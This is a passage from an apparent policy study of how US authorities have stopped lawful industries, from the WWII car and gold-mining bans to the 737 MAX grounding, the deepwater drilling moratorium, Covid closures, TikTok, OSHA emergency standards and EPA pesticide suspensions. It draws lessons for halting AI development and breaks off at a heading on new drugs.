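Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the war, are the other famous case. The first ship took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks. In November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, mainly as a publicity stunt. This program also began in peacetime. According to *Relative Efficiency of Shipyards Building Liberty Ships*, the government awarded contracts for 312 of the ships to nine yards between March and May 1941.

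Economists have often used Liberty ships to show how much workers learn by repeating a task. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) re-examined the evidence using contemporary records. The estimated effect of learning changed when he accounted for investment in the yards, and some of the apparent gain in productivity had come at the expense of the ships' quality. A government that follows this example should expect to need investment in equipment as well as practice, and to accept some loss of quality.

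The government offered firms generous terms for this work. Cost-plus contracts repaid a manufacturer's costs and added a profit, so a company had little fear of ruin when it accepted an order for something it had never made. A 1940 tax law let companies write off new defence plants at 20 percent a year instead of 5 percent. Over three years of war, a company could deduct $6 million on a $10 million plant rather than $1.5 million. Where that wasn't enough, the government's Defense Plant Corporation, created in August 1940, paid for a factory, kept ownership of it and leased it to the company that ran it. EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II* calls the cost-plus system lucrative for industry but very wasteful, and a Senate investigation under Harry Truman exposed much of the waste.

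By December 1941, the country had contracts, new plants and officials with some practice in allocating steel. *Workhorse of the Fleet*, the American Bureau of Shipping's history of the Liberty ship, concludes that large-scale production came much more quickly after Pearl Harbor because of this preparation. When Lester Brown wrote that American industry converted to war "within a matter of months", he was describing the end of a process that had begun a year and a half earlier.

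### The end of car production

The same war economy also included bans, which are the best evidence that mobilization can tell us something about prohibition. The largest, on the American car industry, began with a quota. In the spring of 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who directed the Office of Production Management, limited the 1942 models to about 4.16 million cars and trucks, a fifth below the 5.2 million expected for the 1941 models. Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit* pointed out that the industry had exceeded the new quota in only six years of its history, so the first cut did little harm.

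Tighter limits followed. Officials called eighteen manufacturers to Washington for a meeting on 21 August, according to *Defense* (1941), the Office for Emergency Management's weekly bulletin. Another bulletin, in the federal archive govinfo, announced that factories would have to make at least 51 percent fewer passenger cars in January 1942 than in January 1941. It also reported that officials had suspended the aluminium operations of a company that broke the rules on scarce materials, and were checking 1,800 other foundries.

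The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the gradual approach. On 1 January 1942 the government froze car sales. A few days later Leon Henderson, the official in charge of prices, told Detroit that civilian production would end on 1 February. Around 21 January Donald Nelson, head of the new War Production Board, ordered the halt, which covered cars and light trucks regardless of existing contracts, according to *Halt in Manufacture*, a wire report in the National Library of New Zealand. The last cars left the factories in February, but accounts differ on the exact day. Automotive History's *January 31, 1942 The Last Pre-War Chryslers, Plymouths and Studebakers* implies 2 February, while Rosie the Riveter's *Rationing on the Homefront* says that the last Ford appeared on 10 February and the last official day was 22 February.

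Measured from Pearl Harbor, the order time was about 45 days. The effect time was between two weeks and a month, depending on which account of the last car is right. This was very fast for shutting down one of the country's biggest consumer industries, and the shutdown lasted until 1945. But measured from Knudsen's first quota, stopping car production took most of a year.

The manufacturers put up little resistance. A New York Times report from the time, quoted in Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*, described resignation and some resentment in Detroit. The short notice was more of a surprise than the ban. The head of the United Automobile Workers, the industry's main union, called rapid conversion to war production the most important task before the nation. Both the companies and the workers could see that the factories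 would soon replace cars with tanks, aircraft, guns and military trucks made under government contract.

Car dealers had no war contracts to replace their lost trade, and they fought harder. Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production*, a modern retelling, says that the ban was originally due to start on 15 January. After more than 400 dealers met a House of Representatives committee, the government chose 2 February instead. The dealers seem to have won the only delay, though it was only 18 days and manufacturers may have had their own reasons to want it.

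The government also made the sudden ban much easier to bear by holding back a stock of about 520,000 new cars, which it released to doctors, police officers and other people whose driving it considered essential. Nelson expected this stock and the January output to meet foreseeable military needs too.

### Gold mines and Order L-208

The government treated gold mining more harshly. Copper and the machinery for mining it were scarce in 1941. Gold has few military uses, so officials gave gold mines a low priority for new equipment, and later the lowest. By March 1942 the larger gold mines were working with the machinery and supplies they already had. Then the copper mines ran short of skilled labour because miners had joined the armed forces or left for better wages, and officials noticed that the gold mines still employed many miners.

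On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which required gold mines to close as quickly as possible. Under the order's text, which FindLaw reproduces with the later court case, a mine could not break new ore after 7 days. After 60 days, on 7 December, it had to stop all work except what was necessary to keep the shafts safe and the machinery in repair. Very small mines could keep operating, and an owner who faced exceptional hardship could appeal to the board by letter. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison or lose access to rationed materials.

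Unlike the carmakers, the gold mines got no war work in exchange, because they couldn't produce copper or tanks. The order stopped the mines but gave the copper industry little of the help the government had hoped for. Miners were free to choose their next job, and the number who moved to copper and similar mines was, in the Supreme Court's words, "disappointingly small".

| | Car production | Gold mines |
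|---|---|---|
| First restriction | Quota a fifth below expected output, spring 1941 | Low priority for equipment, 1941 |
| Stop order | January 1942 | 8 October 1942 |
| Order time from Pearl Harbor | About 45 days | 305 days |
| Time allowed to stop | About 11 days after Nelson's order | 60 days |
| Main relief | Stock of 520,000 cars for essential drivers | Exemption for small mines |
| Replacement business | War contracts | None |
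| End of the ban | 1945 | 30 June 1945 |

The mine owners complained to Congress almost immediately. In 1943 two bills aimed at the order itself died in House committees, and a bill to protect the owners from their creditors passed the Senate but went no further. The first bill to compensate them, in 1945, failed, as did several later ones. The first lawsuit over the order was not filed until 1950, almost five years after the order ended. The Court of Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, dismissed it. The same court ruled differently in 1952, when other mines brought a more detailed case. That summer Congress passed a law letting mine owners sue even if they had missed the deadline, and in 1956 the court ruled that six companies deserved compensation.

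The government appealed, estimating that it might owe between $30 million and $60 million. On 16 June 1958, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining*, the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government owed nothing (Ballotpedia, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. et al*). The majority held that the closure was not a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment, because officials had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. The officials had regulated scarce machinery and labour in wartime, and the owners' losses were incidental to that. In November the Court of Claims withdrew its earlier awards (Counsel Stack, *Central Eureka Mining Co*, 1958).

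Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines, which was for them to shut down completely and release their miners, and that the right to payment shouldn't depend on whether an official planted an American flag on the site. He also wrote that L-208 was the only order of the war whose terms forced a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe cost. The car ban was different because carmakers kept their businesses when they stopped making cars, while the gold mines had nothing else to do. Justice Felix Frankfurter, the other dissenter, didn't reach the question of compensation because he wanted the lower court to decide first whether Congress had meant to grant it in the 1952 law.

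The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears that compensating the losers makes a stop order more durable. The carmakers largely cooperated, while the mine owners pursued the government for more than fifteen years. But L-208 lasted two years and eight months without any compensation, and the board withdrew it when the need had passed. The mine owners' early attempts to have Congress lift the order failed, and their later campaign was for money. No mine owner challenged L-208 in court while it was in force, although the Court later observed that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, which steel companies had obtained in 1952 against a presidential seizure of their mills.

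Standing authority seems to have mattered more. L-208 rested on a June 1940 law that let the president give military orders priority, and Congress had since extended that law to cover the allocation of scarce materials. The board could therefore close an industry without a vote in Congress. The mine owners' allies needed to pass a law to overrule the board, but their bills never reached a vote in the House. The difficulty of passing a law thus protected the order, as Tsebelis's account of vetoes would predict.

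### How far the bans apply to AI

These cases disprove the strongest version of the objection to mobilization precedents. The government stopped two lawful industries while it was building on a huge scale, and it did so through the board that managed war production. The Second World War is therefore stronger evidence that the United States could halt AI development than the vaccine contracts are.

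But the bans depended on an unusual emergency. Japan had attacked American territory, millions of families had someone in uniform, and a carmaker that insisted on selling sedans would have seemed disloyal. People also expected the restrictions to end with the war. Officials who wanted to halt an AI training run might have to act on a technical forecast, before anyone had died, and might be unable to say when the halt would end. The business closures during the Covid pandemic better show what happens without an enemy.

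Government control of materials may carry over to AI better than wartime patriotism. By 1942 the government decided who could have steel, copper and machine tools, so it could punish a disobedient company by cutting off its supplies. Very few companies supply the most advanced AI chips, which could give a government similar leverage. But cutting off supplies doesn't necessarily stop existing operations. Gold mines had received almost no new equipment by March 1942, yet the larger ones were still operating in October because they had enough machinery on hand. Existing data centres would also keep running if a government cut off the supply of chips, so stopping them would require a shutdown order like L-208.

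Neither wartime ban needed full compliance to work. If one mine had secretly kept fifty men underground, the war effort would have lost only those fifty workers. The board could exempt small mines, and the copper supply didn't depend on gold miners in other countries stopping work. The bans are therefore no evidence that a government can achieve the near-total compliance that a danger such as superhuman AI would require, where a single violator could be enough to cause disaster.

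A government could pay AI companies to use their data centres for something else during a halt, such as medical research or defences against cyberattack, much as war contracts paid carmakers to make tanks. The companies' owners and staff might then resist the halt less. But a factory that had replaced its car-making equipment with machinery for tanks couldn't easily go back to cars, and an inspector could see that on a visit. A data centre's conversion would be easier to reverse and harder to check, because it can switch from medical research to training a forbidden model with the same hardware.

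## Case histories of peacetime stop orders

American officials have also stopped lawful businesses in peacetime. In the four cases below, they grounded an airliner, suspended deepwater oil drilling, closed shops and restaurants during the Covid pandemic, and banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The orders differed greatly in how fast they came and how long they lasted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

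On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The House Transportation Committee (2020) traced both crashes partly to new flight software. Boeing had added the software because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, but a false reading from one sensor could make the software force the nose down.

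China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how governments halt dangerous activities, notes that the FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. The American order time is 3 days measured from the second crash, but 135 days measured from the first.

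A federal statute already allowed the head of the FAA to issue orders that take effect immediately when an emergency threatens air safety. The agency's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), shows how little proof this power requires. Wreckage and satellite data suggested similarities between two crashes, and the FAA grounded every 737 MAX because of "the possibility of a shared cause". Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its licence to operate, and anyone who objected had 60 days to ask an appeals court for review.

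The order grounding the 737 MAX took effect within a few hours. Only three American airlines flew the plane, and they had about 70 between them. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* puts the number grounded worldwide at 393.

Nearly all the delay in stopping Boeing 737 MAX flights came before the FAA ordered the grounding. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that faulty sensor data could send the aircraft into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler, but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 the agency's own risk analysis, which Congress published a year later, estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA waited for new software that Boeing was developing.

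The FAA hesitated even after the second crash. It publicly defended letting the aircraft fly while one of its engineers was drafting an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard, according to KTVZ's report on a later inspector general's review. Officials told the inspector general they had wanted more detailed data before deciding, AVweb reported. They may also have been reluctant to doubt an aircraft the agency had certified as safe two years earlier.

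Boeing at first resisted grounding the 737 MAX, and its chief executive telephoned President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the aircraft. The next day, after foreign regulators had closed most of the world's airspace to it, Boeing itself recommended a grounding, and Trump announced the order. Neither Boeing nor the airlines challenged the order in court, where a win would have gained Boeing little because of the foreign bans.

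The order had no end date, and the FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) allowed each aircraft to return to service only after the repairs required by a separate directive. Airlines had to install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight without passengers, and their pilots needed new training. Perez notes that the 2013 grounding of another Boeing airliner, the 787, also ended when a repair was proven, not on a set date, and that AI governance has nothing comparable.

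The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. The government paid no compensation, though Boeing paid its airline customers for some of their losses. The order probably lasted because everyone involved could see how it would end. Boeing had a strong reason to fix the aircraft, and travellers could fly on other models in the meantime.

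### Deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), a Fifth Circuit appeals court ruling on the dispute that followed, describes the government's response. On 30 April President Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to review offshore safety. About a week later Salazar froze new drilling permits. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, he suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, and a notice two days later defined deep water as depths over 500 feet.

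Salazar also used standing authority. A statute on offshore leasing lets his department suspend work that threatens serious harm to people, property or the environment. The moratorium stopped drilling at 33 wells. It did not apply to the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil, according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies. Drilling did not stop at once, because crews first had to reach a point where they could safely close off the well.

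Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply the rigs, sued on 7 June, and about 40 other companies joined it. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana granted an injunction against the moratorium. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), he held that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it hadn't connected its evidence to so broad a ban. He did not deny that the department could suspend drilling.

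He found several gaps. The department's safety review discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the ban began at 500 feet. The review didn't analyse the danger at the 33 wells, and most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Officials hadn't considered suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules. The review's summary also implied that seven outside experts had endorsed its recommendations, but five of them had never agreed to a blanket moratorium.

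Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Nine years later the FAA grounded every 737 MAX because two had crashed, and no court objected. The FAA could point out that the aircraft had almost identical designs, while the rigs had different owners, crews and equipment. But the rigs did share a danger, because the response to the BP spill was using all the available containment equipment, and a second blowout anywhere in the Gulf would have been much harder to control. The government raised a version of this argument before Feldman, who treated it mainly as an embarrassing admission.

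Little drilling resumed after the injunction. On the day of the ruling, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order, and six days later one of his assistant secretaries told the industry the same thing at a meeting in Washington. One executive there took it as a warning not to spend money restarting work that a second moratorium would soon halt. On 8 July the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, partly because the department hadn't shown that any drilling was about to resume.

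On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another with the same scope. The new order defined the banned drilling by its equipment rather than by depth, and he supported it with a much longer explanation, which included the shortage of spill-response equipment. He lifted it on 12 October, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. The first order was in legal force for only 25 days, but the two together stopped most new deepwater drilling for about four and a half months.

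Feldman later held the department in contempt of court for evading his injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) recalls criticizing that decision as "beyond the pale". The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Salazar had intended to restore the moratorium from the start, but held that the injunction covered only the May order and was based only on the department's failure to explain itself. The majority wrote that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that the department had no power to order such a halt. The dissenting judge feared that the ruling would encourage others to find creative ways around court orders.

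An agency with clear authority can therefore lose in court and still keep an activity stopped, if its mistake was in its explanation. It can also stop an activity without any order. Before lifting the moratorium, the department issued stricter rules for drilling permits, which some companies called a "de facto moratorium", according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. It did not approve a new deepwater well of the kind it had suspended until the end of February 2011, nine months after the original order.

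Government and industry estimates of the moratorium's economic effects differed widely. The federal agencies calculated that it would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 Gulf Coast jobs and reduce drilling companies' spending by $1.8 billion. *New Study* (2010), from the oil industry's trade association, API, publicized an economist's estimate of 19,536 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity lost. *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, explains most of the gap in jobs. The agencies' standard method also produced an estimate of nearly 20,000, but they assumed that the true effect would be 40 to 60 percent of that, mainly because companies were keeping their crews.

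Some evidence supported that assumption. By mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas had continuing unemployment claims that they attributed to the moratorium, and employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on drilling had risen slightly between April and July. But self-employed workers couldn't normally claim, and the spill clean-up was creating temporary jobs in the same places. Perez cites a later estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs, which is hard to attribute to the moratorium alone, since fewer than 10,000 people worked on the affected rigs. The government didn't compensate the companies, but BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers.

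### State business closures in 2020

In March 2020 American governors closed far more businesses than any federal agency ever had. Officials announced the country's first known Covid death on 29 February. On 15 March the governor of Ohio ordered restaurants and bars to stop serving customers on the premises at nine that night. On 19 March California told its residents to stay at home and closed every business it didn't consider essential. More than 40 states had a stay-at-home order by early April. California's order came 19 days after the first announced death and 58 days after the first confirmed American case.

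Governors could move this fast because state law already gave them the power. American states have broad authority to protect public health, and the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination under that authority in 1905. State emergency statutes typically let a governor declare a disaster and restrict movement or close buildings without waiting for the legislature. Each governor also decided alone, so a state such as South Dakota could stay open without delaying the others.

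The orders took effect within hours or days. By the last week of March, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, was recording almost no seated diners in the United States. But fear of the virus, more than the orders, kept customers away from businesses. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data to compare similar businesses across state and county borders where only one side had ordered closures. Visits fell by about 60 percent overall, and the legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that.

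Fear made the closures easier to enforce because it kept customers away, and a restaurant without customers loses little by closing. An AI company under a stop order might still have millions of customers, so getting it to comply could be much harder.

Officials also let a large part of the economy stay open. Every state exempted a long list of essential businesses, and Pennsylvania received more than 40,000 applications when it let other firms request waivers. Some firms disobeyed. The carmaker Tesla kept its factory in Fremont, California, running for several days after the county's order in March. In May its chief executive, Elon Musk, restarted production against the county's instructions and invited officials to arrest him. As a large employer that could threaten to leave the state, Tesla had more leverage than a small business such as a hair salon. Officials arrested nobody, and within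 days the county agreed to let the factory reopen with safety measures.

Enforcement against small businesses could fail as well. When a Dallas judge jailed a salon owner for refusing to close, the Texas governor, who had issued the closure order, removed jail as a penalty. The state's supreme court ordered her release two days after her sentencing.

The federal government paid for much of this, though it had ordered none of the closures. On 27 March Congress created a $349 billion programme of small-business loans that would be forgiven if firms spent the money mostly on wages. It also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. The loan money ran out on 16 April, less than two weeks after applications opened. Firms could get loans whether or not a governor had closed them, so these payments weren't compensation in the legal sense. When Pennsylvania businesses argued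 that the state had taken their property, the state's supreme court held that a temporary closure for public health was not a taking.

The payments probably reduced resistance in the spring, but they didn't keep the orders in place. Georgia let gyms and hair salons reopen on 24 April, the day the president signed a law adding more than $300 billion to the loan programme. California allowed shops to offer kerbside collection on 8 May, 50 days into its order. On 13 May Wisconsin's supreme court struck down that state's order because the health department had skipped the procedure for making rules, and some bars filled up that night. By late May every state had begun to reopen. Many restrictions later returned in weaker forms, so a single figure for how long they lasted would be misleading.

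### TikTok

The Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, which had about 170 million American users by 2024. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on those users or influence what they saw.

The government first tried to ban TikTok under an existing power, a 1977 law that lets presidents block foreign transactions in an emergency. President Trump issued the order in August 2020, but two federal judges blocked it within months, largely because the law exempts personal communications and informational material such as films and photographs. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021. Existing authority helps only if it covers the activity, and this law, written before the internet, didn't cover a video app.

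Congress moved quickly once members introduced a bill on 5 March 2024. Two days later TikTok asked its users to telephone their representatives, and so many did that some offices couldn't handle the calls. But the campaign seems to have confirmed legislators' fears about the app's influence, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day. Its supporters then attached it to a package of military aid for Ukraine and Israel, which gave doubtful senators a reason to accept it. Biden signed the package on 24 April. The order time was 50 days from the bill's introduction, but more than three and a half years from the first attempted ban.

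The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop distributing or supporting the app, or pay up to $5,000 for every American user who could reach it through them. With 170 million users, the theoretical maximum was

170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion.

Although TikTok had many users, the government could stop it by threatening penalties against only a few companies, including Apple, Google and Oracle. These companies had far more to lose from the penalties than from dropping TikTok.

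TikTok and some of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. The justices reasoned that Congress was targeting a foreign government's access to Americans' data, not any particular message, and they gave weight to the political branches' judgement about national security.

TikTok shut down its US service on the evening of 18 January, hours before the ban's deadline, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Service resumed around midday on 19 January, after Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised to delay the ban and protect the companies from penalties.

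On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to wait 75 days before enforcing the law that required TikTok to be sold or banned. The law allowed one 90-day extension, but only if the president certified that a sale was well under way, and he didn't. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores, because a less friendly government could later have imposed ruinous penalties. They restored it on 13 February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no liability.

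Trump then extended the delay several times. American courts rarely let anyone force the government to prosecute, and no powerful group was losing money because TikTok stayed open. Public support for a ban had also fallen, from 50 percent of Americans in March 2023 to 32 percent in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture led by Oracle and two investment firms, keeping a stake of just under 20 percent. The law thus produced something like the sale Congress wanted, a year late. Critics doubt that the deal fully separates TikTok from ByteDance, because ByteDance still licenses the algorithm that selects videos. The law failed as a stop order because one president could leave it unenforced, even though Congress had passed it by large majorities and every justice had upheld it.

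TikTok is the closest of the four cases to a ban on a popular AI service. It shut down in one evening, which shows that an order against a few app stores and hosting companies can work fast. But the shutdown could be reversed just as quickly, and TikTok returned within a day. Its users' attachment to it gave a politician a good reason to bring it back.

### The four cases compared

| | 737 MAX | Deepwater drilling | State closures | TikTok |
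|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Standing authority | Standing authority | Standing authority | New law |
| Order time | 3 days from the second crash, 135 from the first | 38 days from the explosion | 19 days from the first announced death (California) | 50 days from the bill, over three and a half years from the first attempt |
| Effect time | Hours | Days or longer, while crews secured wells | Hours to days | About 270 days, set by the law |
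| Durability | 616 days | 25 days for the first order, about four and a half months for both | 50 days to the first easing (California) | Less than a day for the app, 25 days in the app stores |
| Actors | One manufacturer, three US airlines | Operators of 33 wells | Millions of businesses | One owner, a few app stores and hosts |
| Government compensation | None | None | Loans and benefits, not tied to closure | None, but the owner could sell |

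The orders based on standing authority came sooner after visible deaths than the TikTok law came after the first attempt at a ban. This fits the prediction that existing powers and visible harm both shorten the time needed to issue an order. Because those two conditions occurred together, the cases can't show which mattered more. The number of actors predicted little about how quickly an order took effect or how long it lasted. Millions of businesses closed almost as quickly as three airlines grounded their aircraft, and the ban with the fewest companies to control collapsed first. Compensation doesn't explain durability either, since the longest-lasting order provided none.

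Four famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember stop orders that were dramatic or ended in a fight, so the table probably makes such orders look less durable than they usually are. The FAA issues hundreds of safety directives a year, and airlines carry out most of them without public attention.

Order times are biased in the other direction, because the table includes only cases that ended in an order. If officials knew about a danger and never acted, the case has no order time and is left out. Including asbestos would have changed the comparison considerably. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products under its existing powers and issued it in 1989. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of it two years later, and the agency didn't ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States until 2024.

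## Agency and court records: how emergency restrictions fare over many uses

Counting every use of an emergency power avoids the bias towards famous cases. Three American agencies have used such powers often enough, or over a long enough period, for a count to be useful, and their results differ widely. Courts have blocked most of the emergency workplace rules challenged before them, while temporary bans on new drugs nearly always hold.

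### Workplace rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most private employers in the United States, and its rulemaking is usually slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) cites a review of 59 major rules from 1981 to 2010, which found that the rules took an average of 93 months from first formal consideration to final text. A 1970 statute lets OSHA issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect the day it is published, without public comment, and OSHA then has six months to write a permanent rule.

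OSHA issued eleven of these standards between 1971 and 2021.

| Year | Subject | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | No challenge |
| 1973 | Organophosphorus pesticides | Struck down |
| 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Upheld for twelve, struck down for two |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | No challenge |
| 1976 | Diving | Stayed |
| 1977 | Benzene | Stayed |
| 1977 | DBCP, a pesticide | No challenge |
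| 1978 | Acrylonitrile, used in plastics | Court refused a stay |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Stayed |
| 2021 | Covid-19 in health care | OSHA withdrew it before any ruling |
| 2021 | Covid-19 vaccination or testing | Stayed |

Eight of the eleven standards faced legal challenges. Courts ruled on seven, blocking five entirely and one in part. (The text of the Congressional Research Service report counts only four as blocked entirely, apparently leaving out the 2022 stay listed in its table.) Seven rulings are too few for a reliable percentage, but this is a poor record for an agency that Congress had expressly allowed to issue emergency rules. It weakens the prediction that standing authority makes an order last. Most of these standards limited workers' exposure and left the business running, so they burdened companies less than a stop order would.

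The 1983 asbestos standard shows how hard the legal test can be to meet. OSHA claimed that exposure during the standard's six months would eventually kill 80 workers. The Fifth Circuit found too little support for that figure and thought the standard overlapped with existing rules on respirators. OSHA replied that those rules were hard to enforce, but the court said this hardly justified using "the most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal". The agency didn't issue another emergency standard for more than 37 years. AI regulators facing a similar test would need to show what a model was likely to do within a few months, which would be very difficult if their evidence was a forecast.

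OSHA issued the vaccine-or-test rule on 5 November 2021, 57 days after President Biden announced it. It covered about 84 million workers, whose employers had to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The Fifth Circuit stayed the rule the next day. On 17 December another appeals court lifted the stay, and on 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court imposed a new one. The rule was in legal force for about 28 days. OSHA had promised not to penalize anyone before 10 January, so employers risked fines on only three of those days.

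In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court's majority focused on whether OSHA had the authority to issue its Covid rule. Congress had allowed the agency to regulate dangers at work, and the majority regarded Covid as a danger of daily life that people also met at work. The majority expected Congress to "speak clearly" before an agency used a power of vast economic and political significance, and found it telling that OSHA had never issued a comparable rule in half a century. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that less than two years earlier, OSHA had told a court that the statute didn't authorize sweeping health standards affecting life outside work. The government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, but the majority said that weighing lives against costs was a job for elected officials.

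On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let the health department require vaccination at hospitals and other facilities that accept federal health insurance money. The department had issued similar rules before, according to JD Supra. The rule was also a condition of payment, so a hospital could in principle avoid it by giving up the money. This is weak evidence that restrictions on firms are more likely to survive in court when the government is paying those firms, because the hospital rule was also narrower and more obviously related to health. Attaching conditions to federal payments would give officials less leverage over an AI company that earns most of its revenue from private customers.

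An emergency standard can also lapse without losing in court. OSHA withdrew most of its health-care standard in December 2021 because six months had passed and the permanent rule wasn't ready. In the 1970s OSHA replaced five emergency standards with permanent ones within a year, but later laws and court decisions added steps to the process. A six-month emergency power is of limited use if the permanent replacement usually takes years.

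### Pesticides

A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. EPA can cancel the registration, but the manufacturer can first demand a formal hearing. Hornstein (1993) found in *Regulating Pesticides* that such hearings had taken more than 1,000 days on average. In an emergency, EPA can suspend a pesticide immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The suspension lapses unless EPA gives notice within 90 days that it intends to cancel the registration.

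EPA first used this power to suspend the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and Silvex in 1979, according to *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 1979). Dow, the main manufacturer, sued on 6 March and lost on 12 April. The judge considered how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what benefits the product brought, and how much EPA knew when it acted. Genetic Literacy Project lists another emergency suspension, of the fumigant ethylene dibromide, in 1983.

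In October 1986 EPA suspended dinoseb, a weedkiller that it feared could cause birth defects in farmworkers' children. Farmers and food processors sued, and in January 1988 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the suspension was arbitrary. Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) explains that the court faulted EPA for not giving itself time to weigh the economic effects even roughly. In June 1988 EPA cancelled dinoseb through the ordinary process, while allowing some use of existing stocks, and the U.S. Court of Appeals affirmed the decision.

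The EPA (2024) announced the next emergency suspension, its first in almost 40 years, on 6 August 2024. It suspended DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions. The order in the Federal Register (2024) gives the history.

| Date | Event | Time until the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | EPA document indicates likely thyroid effects in rats | 25 years |
| 2013 | EPA demands a thyroid study from AMVAC, the only company with a registration | About 11 years |
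| April 2022 | EPA moves to suspend DCPA because the study is missing | 28 months |
| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the full study | 24 months |
| May 2023 | EPA assesses the risk to workers and bystanders | 15 months |

In the study, DCPA disrupted thyroid hormones in fetal rats at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, although a dose ten times higher didn't harm their mothers. EPA estimated that some people handling the weedkiller were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram. The possible effects in children included impaired brain development, which people would be unlikely to trace to a pesticide. Officials face little pressure to hurry when harm is hidden like this, which probably contributed to the delay.

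AMVAC and EPA spent about a year after the risk assessment discussing safer ways to use DCPA. In April 2024 AMVAC voluntarily stopped selling it, but growers still had stocks and EPA could not enforce the halt. EPA's August order took effect as soon as an official signed it, and it banned both sale and use. AMVAC soon agreed to give up the remaining registrations.

The long wait for data was partly a result of weak penalties. Hornstein found that EPA issued 70 notices threatening to suspend pesticides for missing data between August 1991 and February 1992. In 53 cases the company sent the data late, kept its product on the market, and paid nothing for the delay. A critic quoted in the Sierra Club's *EPA Issues Rare Emergency Ban on Weed-Killing Pesticide* says the delays over DCPA added up to nearly three decades of exposure. The law requires a pesticide company to prove that its product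 is acceptable, but that requirement does little good if the company can keep selling while the evidence is missing. A government that depends on AI developers for test results could have the same problem.

The slow start also made the 2024 order easier to defend. EPA had time to work out which growers would suffer without DCPA, and the order includes the rough weighing of risks and benefits that the court found missing in 1986. An agency dealing with a new AI model might not have years to build such a record.

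### New drugs

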